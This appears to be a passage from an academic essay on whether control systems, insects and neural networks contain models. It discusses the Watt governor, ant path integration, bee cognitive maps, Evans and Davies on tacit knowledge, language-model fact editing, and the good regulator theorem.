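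Bechtel's argument is stronger. A thermometer also lags behind a rising fever, yet it represents the patient's temperature. A speedometer needle represents a car's speed even though it affects that speed through the driver who watches it. The hands of a pendulum clock show the time of day even though the equations for the clock don't include it. A mechanic who lifts the governor's arms by hand will close the valve, however slowly the engine is running. One writer who had long favoured van Gelder's argument admitted in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel may have been persuasive on at least part of it.

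So the governor contains a model in the sense used here, though only of the engine's present speed. Some writers would cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 to say that it had to, but the example doesn't depend on the theorem. Van Gelder was mainly arguing against the idea that such control requires computation over symbols, and he is still right about that, because the governor controls the engine very well without using symbols or following a sequence of steps.

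Van Gelder and Robert Port later claimed, in a passage that Bechtel quotes, that the cognitive system is the whole formed by nervous system, body and environment. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), van Gelder summarised the view in the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" and presented it as an open empirical hypothesis. We cannot tell from the choice of mathematics whether such systems represent anything. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the governor in terms of active inference, the theory that organisms act to bring their sensations into line with their predictions. The same device can now serve as an example of prediction in one theory and of doing without representation in another.

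### How a desert ant gets home

A governor is always connected to the engine it controls, but a foraging insect often has to act on something it can't currently sense. A single desert ant, for example, may wander more than ten thousand times its body length from the nest, find a dead insect and run almost straight back to a hole it can't see.

The ant finds its way home by *path integration*, keeping a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled. Suppose it walks 30 metres east, then 50 metres north, then in a straight line to a point 6 metres west and 18 metres south of there. Writing east first and north second, its total is (30, 0) + (0, 50) + (−6, −18) = (24, 32). It has walked about 99 metres but is only 40 metres from home, and reversing the signs gives the way back, 24 metres west and 32 metres south. The ant takes its directions from the pattern of light in the sky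 and its distances largely from its own steps.

Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the step-counting in *The Ant Odometer* (2006). They let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then glued stilts to the legs of some and shortened the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts went about 15 metres before searching for the nest, and those with shortened legs went less than 6. When the ants made both trips on their altered legs, they judged the return distance about right.

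This is hard to explain by coupling alone. The ground looked the same to all the ants, and none could see the nest. They differed in how the length of their steps on the way back related to the distance they had stored on the way out, and their errors went in the direction expected from this difference. An ant that path-integrates therefore has a model of where it is relative to its nest. The model is explicit because the running total is a distinct quantity that the ant's steering depends on.

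The psychologist C. R. Gallistel goes further in *Memory and the Computational Brain* (2009), where he and Adam King argue that an ant's brain must be able to store a number in memory and read it out for addition at the next step. Gallistel thinks that changes to a network's weights do not store quantities in a form that later computation can use, which would mean that connectionism cannot explain even an ant's behaviour.

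Farquharson (2018), in *The Role of Analog Computation in Path Integrating Behaviour*, replies that Gallistel assumes every computation works on symbols. In an analog computation, a physical quantity in the system varies with the quantity it represents. For instance, one could track a journey with two tanks of water, one for east and one for north, by adding a cupful for every metre travelled in the tank's direction and removing one for every metre in the opposite direction. The water levels would always give the current position, and pouring would do the adding, without any numerals. Farquharson argues that a neural network can represent and add an ant's vectors in a similar way. Farquharson and Gallistel agree that the ant stores and computes with quantities, but disagree about whether it needs symbols to do so.

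### Shortcuts without a map

Many researchers have suspected that insects have something richer than a running total. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats form a *cognitive map*, a single representation of their surroundings that relates places to one another. The usual evidence for such a map is a novel shortcut. An animal that has travelled from home to A and from home to B, and then goes directly from A to B, seems to have used something like a map.

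Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built an artificial neural network that takes shortcuts without a cognitive map. Its path integrator holds a *current vector*, the running total of movement on the present trip, and a stored *reference vector* for each of two food sources. To find food, the network subtracts the current vector from the reference vector and steers in the direction of the difference.

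The network also has separate memories for landmarks. Twelve of them are for landmarks along the routes, and each gives a compass direction to follow when the simulated ant comes near its landmark. The network doesn't record the order of the landmarks, and no memory can use the contents of another. A small network of "motivation" units determines which memories are active. These units inhibit one another in pairs, so the ant is either outbound or inbound, and is looking for either source A or source B. An ant on its way home therefore walks past an outbound landmark without responding to it. A landmark that matches the ant's current motivation overrides the path integrator, and its influence fades after a number of steps unless the ant meets another.

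Suppose A is at (24, 32) and B is at (40, 20). The ant walks to A and finds no food, so the unit for A weakens and the unit for B takes over. The path integrator now subtracts the current vector from the reference vector for B, giving (40, 20) − (24, 32) = (16, −12). The ant heads 16 metres east and 12 metres south, straight to B along a line it has never walked. It used only its memory of B, because its current vector already matched the coordinates of A after the walk there. The network cannot subtract one remembered location from another, although the ant's route makes it look as though it did.

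Cruse and Wehner describe an experiment that would distinguish their network from a map. A researcher catches an ant as it leaves the nest and carries it to A, so that its current vector is still (0, 0). When it finds no food there, the network will send it 40 metres east and 20 north, to (64, 52), which is 40 metres from B. An ant with a map would recognise A and go straight to B. On their account, then, an ant can use its memory of B from A only if it walked to A. Fodor and Pylyshyn's tourist with the phrase book has the same kind of gap in ability.

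A simulation without a map can show only that the behaviour it reproduces does not require one. Cruse and Wehner set the landmark memories by hand and did not simulate learning, and their case against the map relies partly on preferring the simpler hypothesis. However, they based the network mainly on what was already known about desert ants, then tested it on behaviour they had not used to design it, including that of honeybees.

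### Do bees have maps?

The strongest evidence that insects have a mental map comes from experiments in which bees were moved. Randolf Menzel and colleagues (2005) trained bees to fly to a feeder, caught them as they left it, and released them somewhere else while tracking them by radar. The bees first flew in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder. After failing to find the hive, they searched in widening loops until most turned and flew directly home. A few went to the feeder first. Menzel's team inferred that the bees had worked out where they were on a map.

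According to Cruse and Wehner, a bee that turned for home had come across a familiar landmark with a stored direction attached to it, and their simulated bee behaves this way. The bees that visited the feeder first are harder to explain, because Cruse and Wehner have to suppose that the outbound and inbound states were both active and alternated. They admit they do not know why this would happen.

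James Cheeseman, Menzel, Gallistel and others tested the landmark explanation in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (2014). Bees use the sun as a compass and correct for the time of day. The researchers anaesthetised some bees for hours, which set their internal clocks back, so any direction they had stored relative to the sun should have been wrong. The bees' initial flights were off course as expected, but once they noticed the error they found the hive about as quickly and accurately as other bees. Allen Cheung and a dozen colleagues replied the same year that there was still no convincing evidence for a map. A bee could also get home by comparing the panorama around it with remembered views, which requires neither the sun nor a map.

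In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* (2023), Zhengwei Wang, Menzel, Gallistel and colleagues came close to running the experiment that Cruse and Wehner had proposed. A returning forager's waggle dance indicates the direction and distance of food from the hive. The researchers caught recruits (bees that had followed a dance) as they left the hive and released them at distant sites. The recruits had not flown to these sites, so a bee with only a set of flying instructions should have flown the indicated direction and distance from the release site and searched around the end point. The recruits first flew in roughly the indicated direction, but their searches were then biased towards the real location of the food and away from that end point.

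This result counts against Cruse and Wehner's network as an account of bees. One could alter the network so that a familiar landmark resets the current vector to the right value for that place. It would then produce the bias without a single picture of the whole landscape, but it would also be combining information from separate memories, which is what their definition of a map was meant to capture. The evidence from bees is only weak evidence about desert ants, which live differently and forage on foot. For both insects, the dispute is about how freely the animal can combine what it has stored, and both sides assume that it has stored something.

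### Absent and abstract things

The standard objection to the view that coupling is enough comes from Andy Clark himself, who never rejected internal representations altogether. In "Doing without Representing?" (1994), he and Josefa Toribio argued that the governor was too easy a case, because the engine's speed is always present and always acting on the arms. They called some other problems *representation-hungry*. Some of these involve things that are absent, distant or merely possible, such as planning next year's holiday or deciding what one would have done if the train had been cancelled. Others depend on abstract properties. Someone asked to pick out everything valuable in a house may choose a gold coin, a painting and a share certificate, which have no physical property in common that could act on the senses as the engine's speed acts on the governor's arms.

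The first part of this objection is persuasive. Whatever lets a system respond to an absent thing must be present in the system or its surroundings, and must vary with the absent thing in some useful way. Examples include the ant's running total and Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built in Brooks's own laboratory. Toto wandered along walls and corridors and set up a small process for each landmark, linked to the processes for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, activity spread outward from that landmark's process until it reached the one for the robot's current location, and the robot set off in the direction the activity had come from. Toto had no central planner, but it needed a map to return to places it could not sense.

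The abstract cases are less decisive. A trained network can sort objects that share no obvious physical property, so something in it must respond to them alike, but that something might be spread across the whole network. Randall Beer and Paul Williams made a related point in 2015 with a simulated agent that had to retain something about one object after it was gone in order to judge the relative size of the next. They analysed the agent first as a dynamical system and then by tracking information about the sizes through it. Each analysis explained things that the other left out. Showing that a system is dynamical therefore does not rule out representations.

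### Tacit representation instead of none

Spitzer thinks that critics of representation offer a false choice between explicit representations and none. Any intelligent system must obtain and use information about its environment, so it would be incoherent to advise engineers to do without representations altogether. In Spitzer's view, the critics' examples count only against explicit representations. The cricket's body tacitly represents how to find a mate, since natural selection gave it features that let it find one. The same explanation can apply to Brooks's layers and Dreyfus's common sense, because a skill that nobody could write out as a list of facts may still be built into how a system works.

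Brooks had considered and rejected a similar proposal. He said that such things differ from standard representations in too many ways, and that the state of the world largely determines what his robots do. The disagreement about the cricket seems to be mostly about wording, since Clark, Brooks and Spitzer could agree on every step between the song and the cricket's next turn.

The distinction is more useful for the ant. The wiring that adds each step to the total works the same way on every trip, so the rule for adding vectors can be tacit. The total differs on every trip, and the ant has to store it in something that changes as it walks. Spitzer's proposal covers the wiring but does not explain what would make that wiring knowledge of vector addition. An ant with a separate reflex for every combination of total and step would get home just as well, and if natural selection had produced those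 reflexes to get the ant home, they would also satisfy Spitzer's conditions.

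## The view that a model can be tacit in a system's causal structure

Some philosophers think that a system can tacitly know a rule it doesn't represent anywhere, provided that one internal cause produces all the behaviour the rule covers. An ant that gets home by using a single mechanism to add up its steps would then tacitly know the rule for adding vectors, while an ant that gets home by a collection of separate reflexes would only conform to it. Philosophers developed this view to explain how people know their own language.

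### Chomsky's grammar and Quine's objection

English speakers turn the statement "The man who is tall is happy" into the question "Is the man who is tall happy?" Hardly anyone says "Is the man who tall is happy?" Speakers move the main clause's "is" rather than the first "is", though few could state this rule. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky explained such abilities by proposing that speakers have tacit knowledge of a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of their language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, all sides in the debate agree that such knowledge, if people have it, is unlike ordinary knowledge.

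The philosopher W. V. Quine objected in 1970 that different grammars can generate exactly the same sentences. One grammar might build "Mary saw John" by joining "saw" to "John" and then adding "Mary", while another joins "Mary" to "saw" first. If a speaker can recite one of these grammars and consults it, that grammar guides her. But if she can state neither, Quine asked what could make it true that she follows one and not the other. Recording more of her speech would not help, because both grammars generate every sentence she might say.

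### A language with a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine in 1981 with an artificial language that has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O". Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" stands for John, "b" stands for Harry, "F" means bald and "G" means happy, then "Fa" means John is bald and "Gb" means Harry is happy.

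One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has 20 axioms, ten for the names and ten for the predicates, plus a rule that a sentence is true if whoever the name stands for has the property the predicate expresses. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so anyone who understands the whole language conforms to both.

Evans proposed that to know a theory tacitly is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. Someone tacitly knows that "a" stands for John if, when she hears "a" with any predicate she understands, she is disposed to judge the sentence true exactly if John has the property in question. As a description of behaviour, this also fits a speaker who has learned the 100 sentences separately, but Evans meant that a single state of the speaker explains all ten of her judgements about John.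 Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, summarises Evans's account as requiring a satisfactory theory of meaning to reflect the causal structure of the states, presumably in the nervous system, that constitute these dispositions.

We can see this structure in how people learn a language or lose part of it. Suppose a learner hears ten sentences, "Fa", "Gb", "Hc" and so on up to "Oj", which use every name and every predicate once, and a teacher tells her what each sentence means. If she forms one state for each word, and can tell which part of the meaning belongs to the name, she will understand the other 90 sentences without further lessons. If she instead forms one state for each sentence, she is like Fodor and Pylyshyn's tourist with the phrase book and still has to learn the other 90.

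Suppose that a small injury destroys the state for "a". The speaker loses all ten sentences about John and keeps the other 90. A speaker with 100 separate states could lose the same ten sentences only by coincidence. If an injury destroyed ten of those states at random, the chance that the lost sentences would all share a name or all share a predicate would be about one in 870 billion, because only 20 of the roughly 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from 100 fit that pattern.

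| | One state per sentence | One state per word, plus a rule of combination |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences a competent speaker understands | 100 | 100 |
| Fewest sentences a learner must be taught | 100 | 10 |
| Sentences lost when the state for one sentence or word fails | 1 | 10 |

Two speakers can agree about every sentence yet differ internally in a way that makes one theory true of one speaker and not of the other. Quine was right that their ordinary speech could not reveal which theory was true of which speaker, but he had no reason to limit the evidence to it.

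Patterns of loss are not a perfect guide to how meanings are stored, however. Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, imagined a speaker whose brain stores the 100 meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid. The cells need two kinds of nutrient; one could flow along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses the meaning of every sentence about John, just as if she had lost a single state for "a". But those ten cells share only a supply line. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), which retells the example, Davies's explanation was that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells.

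He therefore added evidence from how speakers correct mistakes. Suppose the speaker discovers that "a" stands for Jim, not John. If she has one state for "a", a single change corrects all ten sentences. If she has the grid, she must rewrite ten cells and may miss some.

How a speaker revises her understanding can distinguish even theories that differ by one axiom. A third theory of the language has no separate rule of combination but builds the rule into each predicate axiom, so that the axiom for "F" specifies that "F" with any name is true if the bearer of the name is bald. Losing a name or a predicate has the same effect under this theory as under the version with a separate rule. But suppose the speaker learns that all these sentences are about the past, so that "Fa" means John *was* bald. If she has a separate state for the rule of combination, she can update all 100 sentences at once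 by changing that state. Otherwise she must change ten predicate states, and for a while she might take "Fa" to be about the past and "Ga" to be about the present.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why someone couldn't invent another nutrient story, in which accidental plumbing imitates the pattern of revision. Perhaps someone could, but cutting off a supply only has to wipe a cell, whereas this plumbing would have to correctly change the meaning stored in each of the ten cells. A mechanism that did so reliably would be hard to distinguish from a common cause of the kind Davies was looking for.

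### Davies's conditions

In 1990 Davies turned the idea into a general test for tacit knowledge that he could apply to neural networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains the test's three conditions with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires the system's inputs and outputs to represent something, so that an observer can pick out patterns of meaning in them. For instance, completing "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" requires the same fact. *Causal systematicity* requires one component of the system to produce all the transitions that follow such a pattern. A network that had memorised each prompt separately would fail this condition, even if it gave all the right answers. *Syntactic structure* requires the inputs that follow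 the pattern to share a physical property that activates the component. "Syntactic" here refers to that property, not to grammar. The property could be the activity of a unit that is active whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower.

None of these conditions requires the component itself to represent anything, so a system can meet them without containing a statement of the rule. The conditions apply to one pattern at a time, so a network might have tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is but only a list of memorised answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

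Finding a common cause does not show which rule the system knows. Budding describes an image classifier, studied by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that labelled pictures of horses correctly by detecting a watermark. A researcher who used only those pictures could have found a single cause behind all the "horse" answers and mistaken it for knowledge of what horses look like. Testing the classifier on pictures of horses without the watermark would have revealed the error.

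Wright similarly worried that the causal structure might show only that Evans's speaker is sensitive to the forms of words, and not to what they stand for. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports the philosopher Alexander Miller's reply that a theory which has to yield the right meanings for whole sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms look like. This is a fair answer about the theory, but it doesn't show that the state for "a" has any connection with John beyond helping to produce the right judgements about him. Evans's account doesn't require any further connection.

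### Why Davies excluded neural networks

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations strictly meet his conditions. In such a network, the pattern of activations for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", because the surrounding words affect it. The inputs about coffee may then have no property in common. If so, nothing ensures that they all engage the same component, so the network fails the condition of syntactic structure and therefore causal systematicity too.

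Some connectionists readily accepted a conclusion of this kind. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) attributes to Smolensky a "Newtonian" account, on which a grammar describes an idealised part of what a network does, roughly as Newton's laws describe the motion of large, slow objects. The grammar can approximate the network's behaviour well even though embodied knowledge of the grammar does not cause that behaviour. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which the mind contains two systems, or one system with two aspects, and one of them does embody that knowledge.

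The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that Davies's test puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A table fails the test because it has a separate entry for every input, so no component is common to the inputs that follow a rule. A distributed network may fail for the opposite reason, because the same weights take part in almost every transition and no separate component exists for any one rule. The two systems are still very different, because a network that has learned a rule can often apply it to a new input, whereas a table has no output for an input that its maker left out.

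Schröder's remedy was to loosen the idea of a common cause so that one physical basis can underlie several dispositions. For example, the same free electrons make copper a good conductor of both electricity and heat. One set of weights could similarly underlie a network's mastery of many rules. He also separated the claim that a rule is psychologically real from the claim that the rule, on its own, causes anything. This makes the test fairer to networks but less informative. Evans could tell his two speakers apart because one had a state for "a" that could fail while everything else kept working. If the same weights underlie every rule, an injury may damage all the rules at once, leaving no separate failures to observe.

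Schröder also disputed what the test implies about the language of thought. Davies had argued that causal systematicity requires inputs with syntactic properties, and so something like sentences in the head. But a syntactic property in Davies's sense may be very simple. A clerk could send every card about coffee to the same tray because each has a red sticker, and nobody could rearrange the stickers to make a new sentence.

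### Do language models meet the conditions?

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Budding argues that such models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, and that at least some probably do. Their inputs and outputs are strings of words, which refer to things by ordinary convention, so she can describe them semantically with little trouble.

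Budding weakens the condition for syntactic structure. Inputs with similar meanings need only lie close together in the network's space of possible vectors, rather than share an identical property. The first layer of a language model, the embedding layer, turns each word into a vector, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Budding thinks this closeness guides related inputs along the same path through the network.

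Closeness cannot fully replace the identical property that Davies required. "Eiffel Tower" and "Brandenburg Gate" are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so their vectors may well be close, but they have to lead to different answers. Budding may also concede more than she needs to. In many language models, the embedding layer gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs, and only later layers mix in the context. In these models, all prompts that contain the word "coffee" share a property at the point of entry, as Davies required. The weaker condition is still needed for prompts that express the same meaning in different words, such as one that mentions "the iron tower by the Seine" instead of the Eiffel Tower.

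As evidence of causal systematicity, Budding relies on a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in early language models such as GPT-J. They disrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back, which pointed to certain middle layers. Meng's team then changed the weights in one such layer so that the model associated the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The change usually carried over to prompts that reworded the fact, and it didn't affect most unrelated facts. Budding takes this as a sign that the edited part had been the common cause of all the model's answers about where the tower is.

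She calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some spilled into unrelated facts, perhaps because the same units help represent many different things. The network may also store one fact in several layers. A more serious difficulty is that Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits to other layers worked about as well as edits to the layers the tracing method had picked out. An edit to a layer can therefore work well even if the network doesn't store the fact there.

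A successful edit also doesn't show that there was a common cause before the edit. Suppose an engineer puts a device in front of the grid that holds the speaker's 100 separate meanings, and the device turns every "a" into a "b". The speaker then takes all ten sentences about John to be about Harry, and understands the other 90 as before. This looks like a change to a single axiom, but the grid still has 100 separate entries. An edit to a neural network might likewise create a common cause that wasn't there before. Hase's finding is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

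The experiment with ants on stilts has the same limitation, because the stilts would cause the same error whether the ants used a single adding mechanism or a large collection of reflexes. A better test would resemble the injury in Evans's example. A researcher would disable the suspected common cause in an unedited network and check whether all the answers about the Eiffel Tower failed together while answers about other landmarks stayed the same.

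Even a network that passed this test might not know the fact tacitly in Dennett's sense. Budding distinguishes knowledge that is tacit because an observer needs a great deal of interpretive work to find it from knowledge that is tacit because nobody could, even in principle, describe its internal cause in terms of meaning. She allows that a rule researchers can locate and describe would be explicit by the second standard. Dennett's standard depends instead on what the system itself reads and uses. Meng's team suggested that the middle layers act as a memory, responding to "Eiffel Tower" with a vector that carries information about the tower, including its location, and that later layers draw on this vector. If so, the network explicitly represents where the tower is, like the calculator that looks up its sums in a table. The tacit part would be the general procedure for using the memory,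 such as drawing on the location to answer a question about where something is.

Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, warns that "opacity alone is not tacitness", so what a network has learned is not tacit just because its weights are hard to read. Thalmann allows that a network may have a thin kind of know-how within the domain of its training, but denies that this is tacit knowing in Polanyi's sense, partly because training optimises how the network combines its clues and the network does not mean anything by them.

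### Is it knowledge?

Evans himself did not think that tacit knowledge was knowledge in the ordinary sense. He compared it to the state of a rat that has learned to avoid a food which once made it sick. The rat can only avoid the food, though people might say it believes the food is poisonous. As Wright retells the argument, a person with this belief could also keep the food away from her family, serve it to them if she wished them harm, take a little every day to build up a tolerance, or take a moderate dose to get out of an obligation. What she does with the belief depends on everything else she believes and wants.

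A speaker's tacit knowledge that "a" stands for John is like the rat's state in this respect. It helps her understand sentences containing "a" and does nothing else. She can't combine it with her beliefs to reach new conclusions, and she may lack the concepts a linguist would use to state it. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such tacit knowledge isn't any form of knowledge. Evans and Davies found evidence that could single out one theory from its rivals, but this doesn't give the speaker any grasp of that theory.

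Cummins reached the same verdict about computers. He distinguished three ways in which a system can have information that it does not represent:

- The information may lie in the order of the system's operations. Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it gets to the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if nothing in its memory records this.
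- The information may lie partly in the environment, as with the directions to a house that don't contain its location. If Cummins wrote a second set of directions, to his friend Paul's house, nobody could work out from the two sets alone whether he and Paul live in the same place. One would have to follow them, either on foot or on a map.
- The information may lie in a rule that the system executes. A novice who knows that unplugged appliances don't start can infer that he should check the plug. A repair program may simply execute the instruction to check the plug whenever an appliance fails to start. It gets to the plug faster than the novice, without having any belief about why plugs matter.

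The directions would fail Davies's test, because they rely on the layout of the streets and no cause inside them corresponds to the location of the house. The repair program seems to pass, since one instruction produces the check in every case that the rule covers. But Cummins denies that the program has even tacit knowledge of its instruction, because, like the chess program, it cannot reason about the rule it executes. Evans would have agreed that a tacit state is unavailable to reasoning, but he thought it was still worth naming, since it explains why a speaker who understands "Fa" and "Gb" also understands "Ga".

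A system can have a model without having beliefs. Evans's speaker has a state that corresponds to her community's regular use of "a" for John, and this correspondence guides how she interprets other speakers. The speaker with 100 separate states also has a model of the language, but its parts correspond to the use of whole sentences, and none corresponds to the use of "a".

Language models may have tacit states that are less insulated than those Evans attributed to a speaker. Budding reports that after a model was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, it produced text in which someone walking to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. The edit thus affected more than the model's answer to where the tower is. If an edited fact combined with other information in many such ways, it would be closer to an ordinary belief than to Evans's insulated states. But this one example is weak evidence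 of that, because a model that had merely linked the tower to Berlin would probably mention the Brandenburg Gate anyway.

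## The view that an observer ascribes the model, and what the theorems prove

Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge concern the causes inside a system. Dennett approached belief from outside, asking what helps an observer predict a system's behaviour. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits, which Dennett called the *physical stance*. With a copy of the program, they could take the *design stance* and work out what the computer will do if it runs as its designers intended. Most opponents instead take the *intentional stance*. They assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and ask what move would make sense for it. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts what it does, and that having beliefs takes nothing more.

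One difficulty is that how much the intentional stance improves predictions depends on who makes them. A being that could compute the path of every particle would predict no better by taking the stance, even towards people, and it would be odd if people therefore had no beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, test for consistency instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of its situation.) The observer assigns a belief to each physical state of the system, then checks whether the states change as a rational thinker's beliefs would.

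Suppose a dial moves one notch to the right whenever a coin lands heads and one to the left whenever it lands tails. An observer who assumes that the coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time can read the dial as a belief about which rate is correct. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, each head should double the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail should halve them. If the middle notch stands for even odds and the notches to its right stand for 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and so on, the dial always moves to the notch for the correct odds.

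Another observer might assume that the coin lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. Each head should then triple the odds, and the same dial passes the test again. When the dial is two notches to the right, the first observer interprets it as 80 per cent confident and the second as 90 per cent. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) makes the general point that a system's dynamics alone cannot determine which interpretation is correct. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise treats the stance as optional. But the dynamics still limit what observers can ascribe, since a dial that moved at random would fail the test under both interpretations.

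This makes models easy to ascribe, but it doesn't show that a successful system must have one. People who make that stronger claim often cite a theorem from 1970.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, hoped to make modelling compulsory. Engineers had treated a model as one possible aid to controlling something, and brain scientists had only suggested that the brain might build models. A proof that control requires a model would tell both groups what to look for. Their argument uses three sets:

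- S contains the events in the system to be controlled, such as the weather around a greenhouse. Each event has a fixed probability.
- R contains the regulator's possible responses, such as heater settings. A regulator's behaviour consists of the probability of each response to each event.
- Z contains the outcomes, such as temperatures inside the greenhouse. An event and a response together determine the outcome.

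Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are and is defined as H(Z) = Σ p(z) log₂(1/p(z)), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. It is zero when the same outcome always occurs. According to their theorem, the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from S to R, so it makes exactly one response to each event.

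Here is a greenhouse with three kinds of night and four responses:

| Response | Freezing night | Cool night | Warm night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on full | right | too hot | too hot |
| Heater on low | too cold | right | too hot |
| Heater off | too cold | too cold | right |
| Windows open | too cold | too cold | too cold |

Suppose warm, cool and freezing nights are equally likely. One regulator uses no heat on warm nights and low heat on cool ones, but on freezing nights it picks full or low heat at random, with equal probability. The temperature is right with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, so its entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always uses full heat on freezing nights, the temperature is right every night and the entropy falls to zero.

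The proof generalises this improvement. If the same event sometimes leads to one outcome and sometimes to another, the regulator can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the outcome that is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each event. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but choosing among them at random does not lower the entropy further, so the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given event in the same way. Conant and Ashby accepted that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but considered them unnecessarily complex.

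The last row of the table shows how weak the result is. A regulator that opens the windows every night also achieves an entropy of zero, because the greenhouse is always too cold. Low entropy requires only that the outcome be predictable, so this regulator counts as optimal even though it kills the plants. It also counts as a model of the weather, because it makes one response to each event, although the response is always the same and nobody could tell from watching it what the weather was. (Conant and Ashby assumed for convenience that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, which is false here, but the proof doesn't depend on it.) Harwood (2024) works through a similar table in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* and concludes that the theorem is a neat result about entropy that establishes little about models.

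### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth complained in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby also assume the regulator already knows which event has occurred. A device that merely copied the system's state to its output could count as a model of the system. Wentworth first changes the set-up so that the regulator sees only evidence, such as a thermometer reading that settles what kind of night it is. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it worked out the kind of night and chose its response to suit. But a table that pairs each reading with a heater setting behaves the same way without working anything out. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also allows for chance in the outcomes.

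Wentworth then describes a situation in which a regulator must keep a model. Suppose a controller receives a weather forecast at noon and can store something about it until evening, when it learns whether the greenhouse contains lettuces or orchids. It must then decide whether to spend £4 on heating. A frost would destroy £10 worth of lettuces or £80 worth of orchids, so heating is worthwhile for lettuces when the chance of frost is above 40 per cent and for orchids when it is above 5 per cent. Of the three possible forecasts, two are worded differently but both imply a 10 per cent chance of frost, and the third implies a 60 per cent chance.

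If the greenhouse only contained orchids, the controller could heat it every night and store nothing. Since it may contain lettuces, the controller must store whether the chance of frost was 10 or 60 per cent. It doesn't need to record which of the two milder forecasts it received, and shouldn't if storage is limited. So it stores a single digit, 0 or 1, which corresponds exactly to the probability of frost.

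Wentworth proves this for any number of forecasts and tasks, provided the tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities about the system call for different decisions in at least one task. An optimal regulator that stores as little as possible must then store exactly the probabilities that its evidence supports, in some encoding.

Wentworth's result is much better. The stored digit is an explicit representation in Dennett's sense, because the controller reads and uses it, though the rule for weighing costs against risks may be tacit. However, Wentworth assumes that information has to pass through a limited memory and that the regulator is perfect. An animal or a trained network may store more than it needs, and may also store too little to make some decisions well.

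### Beliefs for a thermostat

Some researchers propose changing what it means to have a model. *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, a 2024 paper on "as-if" agency, argues that a theory of agents should cover thermostats even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them.

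The observer first decides what counts as the agent, what counts as its environment, and which combinations of their states are good. The agent is a good regulator if some of the good combinations form a *regulating set*, meaning a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

A thermostat switches a heater on or off. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then sends a "low" signal at 19 degrees or below, which turns the heater on, or a "high" signal at 22 or above, which turns it off. Between those temperatures it sends nothing. The observer decides that any temperature from 19 to 22 is good. Starting from 19 degrees with the heater on, the room warms to 22, the heater goes off, the room cools to 19, the heater comes on and the cycle repeats. The six combinations of temperature and heater state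 in this cycle form a regulating set.

The observer lists the temperatures that accompany each of the thermostat's states in the regulating set, and treats these lists as what the thermostat believes. The temperature is 19, 20 or 21 when the thermostat is on, and 20, 21 or 22 when it is off.

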